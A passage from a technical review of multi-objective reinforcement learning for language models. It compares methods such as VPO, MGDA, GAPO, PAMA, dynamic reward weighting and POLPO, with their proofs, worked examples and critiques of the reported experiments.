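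However, Mukherjee and colleagues grouped 200 prompts into clusters and plotted one point for each combination of policy and cluster, rather than averaging rewards over all prompts. They drew the frontier through the best points, so much of it can come from a cluster of easy prompts on which policies earn high scores for both rewards. A method can therefore look better on the plot without doing better on the harder prompts.

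### Rewarding a set of answers

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, VPO, that seeks a set of answers instead of a set of models. It is designed for systems that generate many candidate answers and search for the best. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to concentrate the policy on a few responses, which leaves few distinct candidates to search through.

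VPO asks the model for m answers in a single rollout, which is one continuous stretch of generated text. The model can see its earlier answers as it writes the later ones, so it can avoid repeating them. Each answer receives a reward vector, and the set S receives the reward

R(S) = E[ max over y in S of w · r(x, y) ],

where the average is over random weights w. In practice VPO draws 100 sets of weights uniformly, finds the best answer in the rollout under each one, and averages the 100 winning scores. All the rollouts for one prompt face the same draws. GRPO then turns the set rewards into advantages.

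VPO differs from ordinary training because it takes the maximum of w · r over the answers in a set. With one answer per rollout, averaging w · r over random weights gives the weighted sum under the average weights, so VPO reduces to ordinary training. With several answers, a set gets a higher reward if different answers score highest under different weights.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove several properties of optimal sets of m responses. They call a response supported if it is the only best response for some range of weights, which is slightly stricter than the definition that allows ties. Let n be the number of supported responses to a prompt. If m is at least n, every optimal set contains all of them, so it contains a best response for any weights a user might later choose. If m is smaller than n, every optimal set consists of m different responses, and at least one optimal set contains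 only supported ones. In this case, allowing one more response always raises the best achievable reward.

The first half of the proof shows that adding a missing supported response to the set raises R(S). Such a response beats every response in the set for some range of weights, and the random draws fall in that range with positive probability.

For unsupported responses, the proof uses the earlier mixing argument. Some random mixture of supported responses is at least as good on every reward as the unsupported response, so replacing the unsupported response with a random draw from that mixture can't lower the expected set reward. At least one response in the mixture must therefore give a set reward as high as the original or higher. Starting from {A, C} in the drain example, replacing C with A gives 0.50 and replacing it with B gives 0.75. The average, 0.625, is higher than the original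 0.58.

The proof describes the sets that maximise R(S) but does not show whether training finds them. All the answers in a rollout share one advantage, so training reinforces an answer that adds nothing to the reward as much as the answers that contribute to it. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest assigning credit to each answer separately as an extension.

### How two set objectives value the same answers

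VPO's set reward and hypervolume score the partial answer C differently. The table shows both measures for four sets from the drain example, with hypervolume calculated from three different reference points, the corners where the rectangles start.

| Set | VPO's set reward | Hypervolume from (−0.1, −0.1) | From (0, 0) | From (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, A} | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0 | 2.00 |
| {A, C} | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
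| {A, B} | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0 | 3.00 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 3.16 |

In the first column, A scores w, the weight on helpfulness, and C always scores 0.4. The set {A, C} scores the larger of w and 0.4, which averages 0.58. The set {A, B} scores the larger of w and 1 − w, which averages 0.75 and never falls below 0.5, so adding C can't raise its score.

When hypervolume is measured from the reference point (−0.1, −0.1), A's rectangle is 1.1 wide and 0.1 high, and B's is 0.1 wide and 1.1 high. Each has an area of 0.11, and they overlap in a square of area 0.01, so together they cover 0.21. C's square has sides of 0.5, and 0.16 of its area lies outside the other two rectangles, so adding it raises the total to 0.37.

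A formula that Mukherjee and colleagues quote explains the disagreement. Up to a constant, hypervolume is also an average over random weights of the best score in the set, but each point v is scored by

min over j of (vⱼ/wⱼ)ᵏ,

where k is the number of rewards and vⱼ is measured from the reference point. VPO averages the best weighted sum, and hypervolume averages the best of these minimums. A minimum favours balanced points such as C.

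The choice matters if the person or program selecting from the set doesn't use a weighted sum. Someone who judges an answer by the lower of its two scores can get at most 0 from {A, B} but 0.4 from {A, C}, even though VPO's reward is higher for {A, B}. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that VPO might not support non-linear rewards at selection time. Their nearly identical example uses a response at (0.49, 0.49).

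Hypervolume also involves an arbitrary choice, the reference point. From (0, 0), A and B cover no area, because each scores zero on one reward. From (−0.1, −0.1), {A, C} has a larger hypervolume than {A, B}, and so does C alone, with 0.25. From (−1, −1), {A, B} has a larger hypervolume than {A, C}. The ranking of these two sets changes when both coordinates of the reference point pass about −0.27.

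The area that only C covers is 0.16 in every case. Moving the reference point farther away lengthens the thin strips that A and B cover, which gives more credit to extreme points. It also makes percentage gains nearly meaningless. Adding C to {A, B} raises the hypervolume by 76% with the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1) and by 5% with it at (−1, −1).

The meaning of HaM's corner at (0, 0) depends on z, which determines which likelihood counts as zero. Raising z moves the corner further from the heads' scores and gives extreme heads more credit.

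Changing the units of a reward does not affect hypervolume comparisons if the reference point changes with it, because every area is multiplied by the same factor. If the reference point stays fixed, the comparison can change. Dividing all the drain scores by ten while keeping (−0.1, −0.1) is equivalent to using (−1, −1) on the original scale, which makes {A, B} the better set. Non-linear rescaling can change the result even if the reference point is moved correctly. For example, taking square roots of the scores raises C's own area from 0.16 to 0.40.

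VPO's reward is more sensitive to units. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the set {A, A} earns 5 and {A, B} earns about 5.05, so including the refusal raises the reward by less than 1%, compared with 50% on the original scale. Uniform random weights treat the rewards evenly only if a unit of each is worth about the same.

Hypervolume comparisons between frontiers are most reliable when they don't depend on the reference point or the number of points. If every point in one set is dominated by a point in another, the second set has the larger hypervolume from any reference point below all the points. When the frontiers cross, the reference point can determine which has the larger hypervolume. A method with more points also has an advantage, because adding a point never reduces the hypervolume. Ren and colleagues address this advantage by giving each baseline the same number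 of weight vectors.

If the deployer can choose among the models at random, A and B can reach every point on the line between them. This raises their hypervolume, measured from (−0.1, −0.1), to 0.71, and C adds nothing. When only average rewards matter, a hypervolume computed from individual points therefore understates what a set of models can achieve.

### What VPO's experiments found

VPO's main claim is that covering many trade-offs can help even when the developer knows the final weights. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with three answers per rollout:

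- Maze: a route earns rewards for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. The step limit lets a route reach the gold corner or the diamond corner, but not both.
- MuSiQue: the model answers a question that combines facts from several paragraphs. Four rewards check its citations and one checks the answer, which counts three times as much as a single citation.
- EUREQA: the model identifies five hidden entities in a chain of clues, with one reward for each.
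- ToolRL: four rewards check the format, tool names, parameter names and parameter values of a tool call.

The main measure, best@k, is the average score of the best of k answers under fixed final weights. The table gives best@30. "Random weights" is GRPO with one answer per rollout and different weights for each training example. Max@k and MaxRL also produce one answer per rollout, but their training objectives account for later selection. Multi-RLVR produces three answers per rollout and sums their scores under the final weights.

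| Method | Maze | MuSiQue | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.714 | 0.423 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| GRPO | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| Random weights | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Max@k | 0.577 | 0.802 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| MaxRL | 0.464 | 0.776 | 0.237 | 0.846 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.436 | 0.633 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.593 | 0.832 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

VPO's advantage depends on having a large pool of candidates. With 30 candidates, it was the best of the trained methods on three tasks and practically tied with Max@k on the fourth, but with three candidates, at least one baseline beat it on every task.

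On Maze, the untrained model beat all the trained ones. GRPO scored 0.432 for any number of candidates, because its answers had become almost identical. VPO preserved more variety than GRPO, but it still scored lower than the untrained model with 30 candidates.

The collapse was similar on MuSiQue. Among 30 answers to a question, the untrained model produced about four distinct reward vectors on average, GRPO 1.3 and VPO 3.3. About 2.4 of VPO's vectors earned at least half the maximum score, compared with 0.9 of the untrained model's. Sampling GRPO's answers more randomly didn't close the gap. GRPO scored 0.788 at its best temperature, while VPO's lowest score was 0.847.

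Two controls rule out simpler explanations for VPO's advantage on MuSiQue. VPO scores three answers per rollout, so it uses more reward evaluations than GRPO. But GRPO with three times as many rollouts still reached a best@3 of 0.763, compared with 0.779 for VPO. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, reached 0.765 with the same extra rollouts, so differences in reward spread don't explain the advantage either.

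The differences between the best methods are less certain, because the main comparison used one training run per method and task. Two GRPO runs on MuSiQue scored 0.728 and 0.767 at the same sampling temperature. That gap of 0.039 is larger than VPO's lead of 0.030 over Max@k.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the random weights. Multi-RLVR uses fixed weights, but unlike VPO it also adds the scores of the answers instead of taking the best one. Max@k takes the best score but doesn't write several answers in one rollout. No experiment tests a model that writes three answers and is rewarded with the best of their scores under the final weights. If such a model did as well as VPO, VPO's gains would come from taking the best score, and covering different trade-offs would be unnecessary.

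Another baseline put the weights in the prompt, much as MO-ODPO does. On Maze it scored 0.205 regardless of the weights it received or the number of candidates it produced. This is weak evidence about conditioning in general, because the baseline scored well below ordinary GRPO and kept the same weights for each maze throughout training, whereas MO-ODPO draws new ones.

### Why variety could help when the weights are known

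If the weights are known and a model can already find the best answer, varied answers add no value. For example, with weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, the best score in both {A, A} and {A, B} is 0.6. Variety helps when the model can't predict which attempt will succeed.

In programming, for example, each test a program must pass can be a separate reward, with the share of tests passed as the final score. Ordinary GRPO discourages a program that passes fewer tests than the group average, even if it passes tests that all the others fail. Under VPO, the same program scores highest whenever the random weights emphasise those tests, so training is more likely to keep its approach long enough to improve it. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose this as one reason why VPO can outperform GRPO on GRPO's own objective.

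They tested it by training a 7-billion-parameter coding model on about 24,000 problems, once with GRPO and once with VPO. They then evaluated both versions on 279 later problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. GRPO solved more problems with a single attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. VPO's best candidate passed a larger share of tests than GRPO's for every number of candidates.

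Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then used both models inside OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly prompts a model for new solutions and gives it the results of earlier ones. They picked the 50 hardest problems, none of which either model had solved in 30 separate attempts, and reported results for the 32 on which both runs completed 200 iterations. With three new programs per iteration, each model made about 600 attempts at each problem. The GRPO model stopped making progress early, while the VPO model continued to find complete solutions.

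Even before the evolutionary search, VPO's best program out of 30 also passed more of the tests on these problems, averaging 44% compared with 26% for GRPO's. OpenEvolve can build on partial solutions, so this result supports the explanation, although it comes from a single pair of trained models.

The benefit disappeared in the one test that used learned preference rewards. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts, a reward model scored responses for qualities such as truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These scores had an average correlation of 0.95 across VPO's responses, so there were few trade-offs to cover. The best of 50 responses scored 0.776 for VPO and 0.779 for GRPO.

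With a single answer, VPO scored 0.700, the same as the untrained model, and GRPO scored 0.741. A chatbot that shows only its first answer would therefore give worse answers if it were trained with VPO instead of GRPO on rewards like these. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict much more, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did not test that pair.

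## Updates that improve every reward at once

The models in the previous section take their weights from a user or a random draw. Other methods compute a separate gradient for each reward and look for a small parameter change that raises every reward. If the step is small enough, the updated policy Pareto-dominates the previous one.

### The shortest combination of the gradients

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the i-th expected reward. A small step in direction d changes that reward by roughly the learning rate times the dot product gᵢ · d. The task is to find a d that makes gᵢ · d positive for every i.

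The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, finds one by taking the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

minimise ‖α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ‖², with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₖ = 1.

Call the result d. To see why it works, move a small fraction t of the way from d towards any gradient gᵢ. The new point is still a weighted average of the gradients, and its squared length is

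‖d‖² + 2t d · (gᵢ − d) + t²‖gᵢ − d‖².

Since d is the shortest average, the squared length of d + t(gᵢ − d) can't be smaller than ‖d‖², however small t is. So d · (gᵢ − d) can't be negative, which means gᵢ · d is at least ‖d‖². Unless d is zero, a small enough step along d therefore raises every reward. If gᵢ has a positive weight in d, moving slightly away from gᵢ also gives a valid average. The same reasoning then shows that gᵢ · d equals ‖d‖² exactly, so all rewards with positive weights improve at the same rate.

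With two gradients, setting the derivative of the squared length to zero gives the weight on the first:

α = g₂ · (g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients are g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their plain average is (1.5, 0.5). Its product with g₁ is 6 and its product with g₂ is −1, so an equal-weight update raises the first reward and lowers the second. The minimum-norm weight on g₁ is 6/26, or about 0.23, and the direction is about (0.154, 0.769). Its product with either gradient is 16/26, or about 0.62, so both rewards rise equally.

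The guarantee slows average improvement. For steps of the same length, the mean of the two rewards rises about half as fast along the minimum-norm direction as along the plain average of the gradients. Any fixed weight on g₁ between 0.2 and 0.33 would also have raised both rewards here. A fixed weight fails only when the gradients change so much during training that the weight falls outside the range that works.

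### Where the updates stop

When the shortest convex combination of the reward gradients is zero, no small parameter change improves every expected reward at once. The policy is then Pareto-stationary, which is equivalent to having a zero gradient with a single reward. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary policy may be only a local optimum, with better policies further away.

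MGDA stops at the first stationary policy it reaches, and the starting point largely determines which one that is. The four-response drain example shows this when there is no KL penalty and the policy has one adjustable number per response. If all four responses start out equally likely, the expected rewards are (0.425, 0.425). Each step adds the same amount to both, so training ends at (0.5, 0.5), an even mix of the hazardous answer A and the refusal B. If the policy instead starts by returning A 70% of the time and each other response 10% of the time, its rewards are (0.77, 0.17). The gap of 0.6 persists, and training ends at (0.8, 0.2), with hazardous answers 80% of the time. Both end points are Pareto-optimal, but the second keeps an imbalance that nobody chose and that came from the initial model.

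A different problem is that the method stops when one reward reaches its maximum, even if another could still rise a long way. The maximized reward has a gradient of zero, so giving it all the weight makes the combined step zero. Progress slows even before that, because the combined step is never longer than the shortest gradient. In GDPO's mathematics experiments, for example, MGDA would have nearly halted progress on correctness once the length reward peaked.

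Each MGDA step is still a weighted-sum update. By the linearity identity, α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ is the gradient of the weighted reward α₁r₁ + … + αₖrₖ with the weights held fixed. MGDA computes the weights from the gradients and tends to give more weight to the reward with the smaller gradient, so the weights depend on the rewards' units. If the first reward in the two-parameter example is multiplied by ten, its weight drops from 0.23 to 0.025. The update then raises the second reward ten times as much as the first, measured in the original units. Rescaling a reward can therefore change which step MGDA takes, although it doesn't change which steps satisfy dominance.

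MGDA can, however, stop in a dent in the frontier, where training on a weighted sum can't. In the earlier example, the restricted policy can mix the partial answer C with A or with B, but not A with B. Shifting from C towards either neighbour raises the equal-weight sum but lowers one of the rewards. Training on the sum therefore moves away from C, while MGDA stays there.

### GAPO and its preference-guided version

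In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that MGDA improves every reward equally. If helpfulness is near its maximum and harmlessness is not, requiring equal gains limits how much harmlessness can improve. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, then finds the shortest combination of the results. Every reward still rises, but in proportion to the p-th power of its gradient's length, so rewards with more room to improve gain more.

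With two rewards and p = 1, GAPO weights the two rescaled gradients equally at every step, without solving for the weights. This is because both rescaled gradients have length 1, and the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint. GAPO then resembles GDPO, except that it normalises gradients instead of advantages.

The preference-guided version, P-GAPO, uses p = 1 and replaces the minimum-norm weights with the user's preference weights. It is identical to GAPO when there are two rewards with equal preferences, but it loses the guarantee when preferences are unequal. The table applies each rule to the two-parameter example, with the weights on the original gradients rescaled to sum to 1. The last two columns give the change in each reward per unit of learning rate.

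| Rule | Weight on g₁ | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.50 | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| MGDA | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 0.26 | 1.22 | 0.43 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 0.29 | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| P-GAPO, preferences 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.59 | 7.72 | −1.51 |

In this example, P-GAPO raises both rewards only if the preference for the first reward is between about 0.41 and 0.59. Outside that range, it raises one reward and lowers the other, which can happen with any weighted sum.

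Abdolmaleki and colleagues' DiME instead handles differences in units by improving a separate policy for each reward and limiting how far each one may move from the current policy. Multiplying a reward by ten therefore has no effect, and only the developer's weights set each reward's influence.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO and the separate helpfulness and harmlessness models from Safe RLHF. Storing a full gradient for each reward takes a lot of memory, so they used only the last layer's gradients. This weakens the guarantee that an update improves every reward, because the gradients for two rewards can be compatible in the last layer but conflict in earlier layers.

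The table shows average scores on two sets of test prompts, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. "Fast RL" is an earlier method that adjusts the reward weights during training.

| Method | PKU helpfulness | PKU harmlessness | HH helpfulness | HH harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
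| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate every other method in the table. Training on one reward alone shows how sharply helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. On the PKU prompts, the model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.52 on helpfulness and −11.77 on harmlessness. The model trained only for harmlessness scored −7.21 on helpfulness and 13.05 on harmlessness, because it refused most requests.

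Li and colleagues rank the methods by the average of the two scores, which is an equal-weight sum, but their comparison includes no model trained on that sum. They test fixed weights only in the P-GAPO experiment, where both methods used preferences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for helpfulness. P-GAPO did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and fixed weights did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods' frontiers dominated that of rewarded soups.

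### PAMA's shortcut

Finding MGDA's weights requires the dot product of every pair of gradients, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) estimates that this takes about 10¹² operations for ten rewards and ten billion parameters. The paper's method, PAMA, needs about ten operations to choose the weights, though the policy update takes as much computation as before.

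The saving comes from the form of the policy gradient. For one sampled response, each reward contributes its advantage times the same vector, the direction that makes the response more likely. The gradients therefore lie on a single line, and the shortest combination of vectors becomes the shortest combination of numbers:

- If some advantages are positive and others negative, suitable weights cancel them and the result is zero.
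- If all are positive, the result is the smallest.
- If all are negative, the result is the one closest to zero.

PAMA also replaces negative advantages with zero before this step, a change to PPO that He and Maghsudi call Noon PPO, short for "no negative". If the rule applies to each response separately, as their pseudocode suggests, PAMA reinforces a response only when it beats the baseline on every reward, and uses only its smallest advantage. This is similar to GD²PO's hard filter, except that PAMA never penalizes a poor response.

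The drain example casts doubt on He and Maghsudi's proof that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary policy. When all four responses are equally likely, A and B each fall below the average on one reward, and C and D fall slightly below it on both. Every combined advantage is zero, so the policy doesn't change. But it isn't Pareto-stationary, because making A and B more likely together would raise both expected rewards from 0.425 towards 0.5. The proof applies to a policy that is a single number with a single gradient, so it doesn't cover several responses competing for probability, each with its own set of weights.

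The experiments compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, an approximation of MGDA that takes less compute. With GPT-2 (125 million parameters) writing film reviews, PAMA scored 2.32 for positive sentiment and 1.42 for length. The weighted sum scored 1.62 and 1.23, and MGDA-UB 1.47 and 1.19. These runs used eight random seeds. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and rewards for humour and length, He and Maghsudi report that PAMA improved both, while the weighted sum mostly improved length.

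Their largest test trained LLaMA-2 7B to be harmless and to write long responses, with one seed.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

PAMA scored highest on harmlessness but lowest on length, although the paper says that it "effectively optimizes both". No method in the table dominates another. The length reward is the number of characters divided by 140, so PAMA's responses averaged about 440 characters, compared with about 750 for the weighted sum. A different fixed weight might have produced the same trade-off as PAMA, but the table has only one weighted-sum result. The comparison with MGDA-UB also changes two things at once, because MGDA-UB kept the negative advantages.

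### Changing the weights during training

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that adjust the reward during training. Neither guarantees that every reward rises at each step.

The hypervolume-guided form starts from weights that a person has chosen. After each update, it scores the new policy on validation data and calculates how much hypervolume the result adds to that of the best earlier checkpoints. In the next update, it multiplies every weighted reward by

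0.5 + 1.5 tanh(added hypervolume).

The factor is 0.5 when the last policy added nothing and approaches 2 when it added a lot. It is the same for all rewards, so it doesn't change the trade-off between them. In effect, the method speeds up training after progress and slows it down otherwise.

With GRPO, even that effect should vanish. The standard formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any factor common to all the rewards and leaves the advantages unchanged.

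The gradient-based form does change the weights. For each reward it computes an influence score,

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₖ),

and multiplies the weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η is the learning rate and μ controls how fast the weights move. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others.

This rule can shift the weights in the opposite direction from the minimum-norm rule. In the two-parameter example, the gradients sum to (3, 1), so the influence scores are 12 and −2. If η/μ is 0.1, equal weights become about 0.80 and 0.20, and the next update lowers the second reward faster than equal weights would. This happens because, in the paper's derivation, the rule chooses the weights that most improve the equal-weight sum of all the objectives at the next step, so the method is a way to maximize that sum.

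In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three rewards of 0 or 1, for correctness, conciseness and clear step-by-step reasoning. They compared their methods with three fixed weightings of these rewards: 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 (accuracy-focused), nearly equal weights, and 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 (efficiency-focused). They used GRPO and two simpler algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO, and averaged the results over each run's non-dominated checkpoints.

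With GRPO, the hypervolume-guided form raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and cut the average answer from 701 tokens to 619 under the accuracy-focused weights, but answers grew from 650 tokens to 731 under the efficiency-focused weights. If the implementation followed the standard GRPO formula, these differences are noise, and results would vary between runs by nearly two points of accuracy and about 80 tokens.

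The gradient-based form looks stronger. With GRPO, it reached 83.6% accuracy and a clarity score of 0.980 using 650 tokens, while every fixed weighting averaged at least 831 tokens. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2 as the model learned to be brief, and most of that weight shifted to accuracy. The method also reached its best checkpoints about six training steps sooner than fixed weights did, out of roughly 70 steps.

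But these runs used a decaying learning rate and almost no clipping. For the hypervolume experiments, Lu and colleagues had trained the same model with the same fixed weights at a constant learning rate. The next table compares the two sets of results for the efficiency-focused weights. Each cell gives accuracy, average tokens and clarity.

| Algorithm | Fixed weights, decaying rate | Gradient-based, decaying rate | Fixed weights, constant rate |
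|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.5%, 842, 0.950 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 | 83.7%, 650, 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 75.5%, 1,361, 0.825 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 | 77.8%, 676, 0.985 |
| RLOO | 83.0%, 824, 0.940 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 | 83.0%, 565, 0.967 |

With GRPO, fixed weights at a constant learning rate nearly match the gradient-based method. With RLOO, they give higher accuracy and shorter answers but slightly lower clarity. The gradient-based method keeps a clear accuracy lead over these weights only with REINFORCE, and even there, nearly equal fixed weights at a constant rate reached 79.8% accuracy with 872 tokens and a clarity of 0.994. Most of the reported advantage therefore comes from pairing the fixed weights with unsuitable training settings.

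Lu and colleagues report better trade-offs on other datasets and models, including a task that rewards database code for being correct and secure. They found only limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shortening answers reduced accuracy. Dynamic weighting seems to have helped most where the rewards conflicted least.

PAMA was also tested and did very badly, with accuracy between 34% and 38% under all three algorithms and answers of more than 1,900 tokens. This may be because few responses beat the baseline on all three rewards at once, so the policy learned nothing from most samples. However, PAMA's code was not public, and the version tested was a reimplementation by the developers of a competing method.

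### The dispute over tuned fixed weights

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks from separate data, had the same argument earlier. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) minimised the plain sum of the task losses and added regularisation and stabilisation techniques standard for single tasks. This matched or beat specialised optimisers in common supervised and reinforcement learning benchmarks. They suggest that many of those optimisers work partly as regularisers, which would explain why a well-regularised sum performs as well.

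Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion from large-scale experiments on language and vision tasks, in which none of the specialised methods improved on what ordinary optimisation of a weighted average could achieve. They also point to common training mistakes that produce suboptimal results, and Lu and colleagues' two sets of baselines show how much training settings can matter.

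The theoretical reply is that some trade-offs cannot be reached with any fixed weights. Li and colleagues cite *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) for the claim that weighted sums are inherently limited in finding balanced solutions. Lu and colleagues make the same argument from non-convex frontiers. The argument applies to language models only if the network is too restricted to mix its answers freely, and none of the language-model experiments shows that non-convexity caused the weighted sum to do worse. The argument also fits the gradient-based form of dynamic weighting poorly, because that method itself follows the gradient of a plain sum.

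The sceptical results don't settle the question for RLHF either. In multi-task learning, a large enough network can often do well on every task, so the conflict between gradients is temporary. In RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict over the same response, and a bigger network doesn't remove that conflict. But tests on language models since 2025 give little reason to expect a different result. P-GAPO won in two of four settings, PAMA's 7-billion-parameter result was incomparable with its baseline, and dynamic weighting lost most of its lead when the learning rate changed.

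### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test needs a sweep of fixed weights wide enough to include trade-offs close to the one the adaptive method reaches. Otherwise the two results will often be incomparable, as they were for LLaMA-2. It also requires choosing the best fixed weights on validation data and tuning the learning rate separately for each method. A useful extra control is to train again with the adaptive method's average weights held fixed. If that model does as well, adapting the weights helped only by finding good ones.

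Comparisons should also use equal compute, which can favour either approach. Keeping a separate gradient for each reward takes an extra backward pass per additional reward, which a count of training steps leaves out. But a sweep of five weightings takes five training runs. An adaptive method that matched the best result of the sweep in a single run would save a developer money even if it never beat that result, and this is probably the strongest practical case for such methods.

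Several seeds are necessary because the reported gains are often small. The main tables for GAPO and dynamic weighting give one figure per setting, with no spread, and PAMA's two larger models had one run each. If identical GRPO runs can differ by nearly two points of accuracy, a one-point lead from a single run is very weak evidence of an improvement.

The evaluation should use new prompts and, for learned rewards, a judge that wasn't used in training. The choice of judge mattered in Li and colleagues' results. On the HH-RLHF prompts, the reward models rated the two versions of GAPO almost equally, averaging 11.19 for p = 1 and 11.23 for p = 2. But when GPT-4o compared responses to 129 ordinary requests and 83 designed to provoke harm, p = 1 was clearly better. Li and colleagues didn't use GPT-4o to compare P-GAPO with fixed weights, so that result comes from the reward models used in training.

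## Learning from dominance between sampled responses

The methods in the previous section compute a gradient for each reward and search for a step that raises every reward. A simpler way to use dominance is to compare the responses that GRPO already samples for each prompt. If one response's reward vector dominates another's, training can favour that response without any weights. It is harder to decide how to treat two responses when neither dominates the other. POLPO leaves such responses unranked, whereas ParetoPO uses weights to rank them. GPDPO keeps ordinary multi-reward training and adds dominance comparisons to it.

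### POLPO: the likelihood of an incomplete ranking

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which software runs several pass-or-fail checks on each response. One response dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. The paper's example has three programs and three tests. The table adds the advantages that GRPO would compute from two common rewards, and the coefficients that POLPO uses instead of those advantages at the start of training.

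| Program | Test results | GRPO, reward for passing all tests | GRPO, reward for share of tests passed | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 |

Program 1 dominates program 3, and program 2 is incomparable with both. No program passes all the tests, so the all-pass reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The pass-rate reward gives a signal, but it discourages program 2 as strongly as program 3, even though only program 2 passes the third test.

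POLPO, short for Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization, starts from the same score as DPO:

s(y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π₀ is a fixed reference model. The Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of rankings, then assigns a probability to every complete ranking of the group. It fills the first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to eˢ, fills the second place in the same way from the responses that remain, and so on.

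Three programs can be ranked in six ways. Program 1 comes before program 3 in three of them: 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3. POLPO adds up the probabilities of these three rankings and minimises the negative logarithm of the total. In general, the loss is

−log( sum of P(ranking) over all rankings consistent with the dominance relations ).

In the example, the sum simplifies to e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₃). The score of program 2 cancels because program 2 can take any place in the ranking, which leaves the DPO loss for program 1 against program 3.

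With several comparisons, the loss usually differs from a sum of DPO losses. Suppose program 1 dominated the other two, which were incomparable. Two rankings are consistent with this, both with program 1 first, and at equal scores their total probability is 1/3. A sum of DPO losses would treat the two comparisons as independent, giving 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. They aren't independent, because both are more likely to hold when program 1 ranks high.

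In the gradient of the loss, each response has a coefficient that acts as an advantage. The coefficients in a group sum to zero and shrink as the model's scores come to agree with the comparisons. If no response dominates another, every ranking is consistent, so the total probability is 1 and the loss is zero.

Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, but POLPO doesn't need to list them. Let H(R) be the probability of ranking the remaining set R without violating a comparison. Then H of the empty set is 1, and

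H(R) = sum over eligible i of [ e^sᵢ / (sum of e^sⱼ over all j in R) ] · H(R without i),

where a response is eligible if nothing left in R dominates it. Eight responses have only 256 subsets, so the calculation is quick. The denominator includes the ineligible responses too, since the loss has to reflect the chance that the model would rank one of them too high. Yamashita and colleagues measured the extra cost over GRPO's loss at less than 0.1% of training time in their coding runs.

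Unlike the drain example, these tasks have an ideal response without trade-offs, because a program that passes every test dominates every program that doesn't. POLPO uses dominance to learn from partly correct programs on the way to a fully correct one.

### Why counting passed tests can mislead

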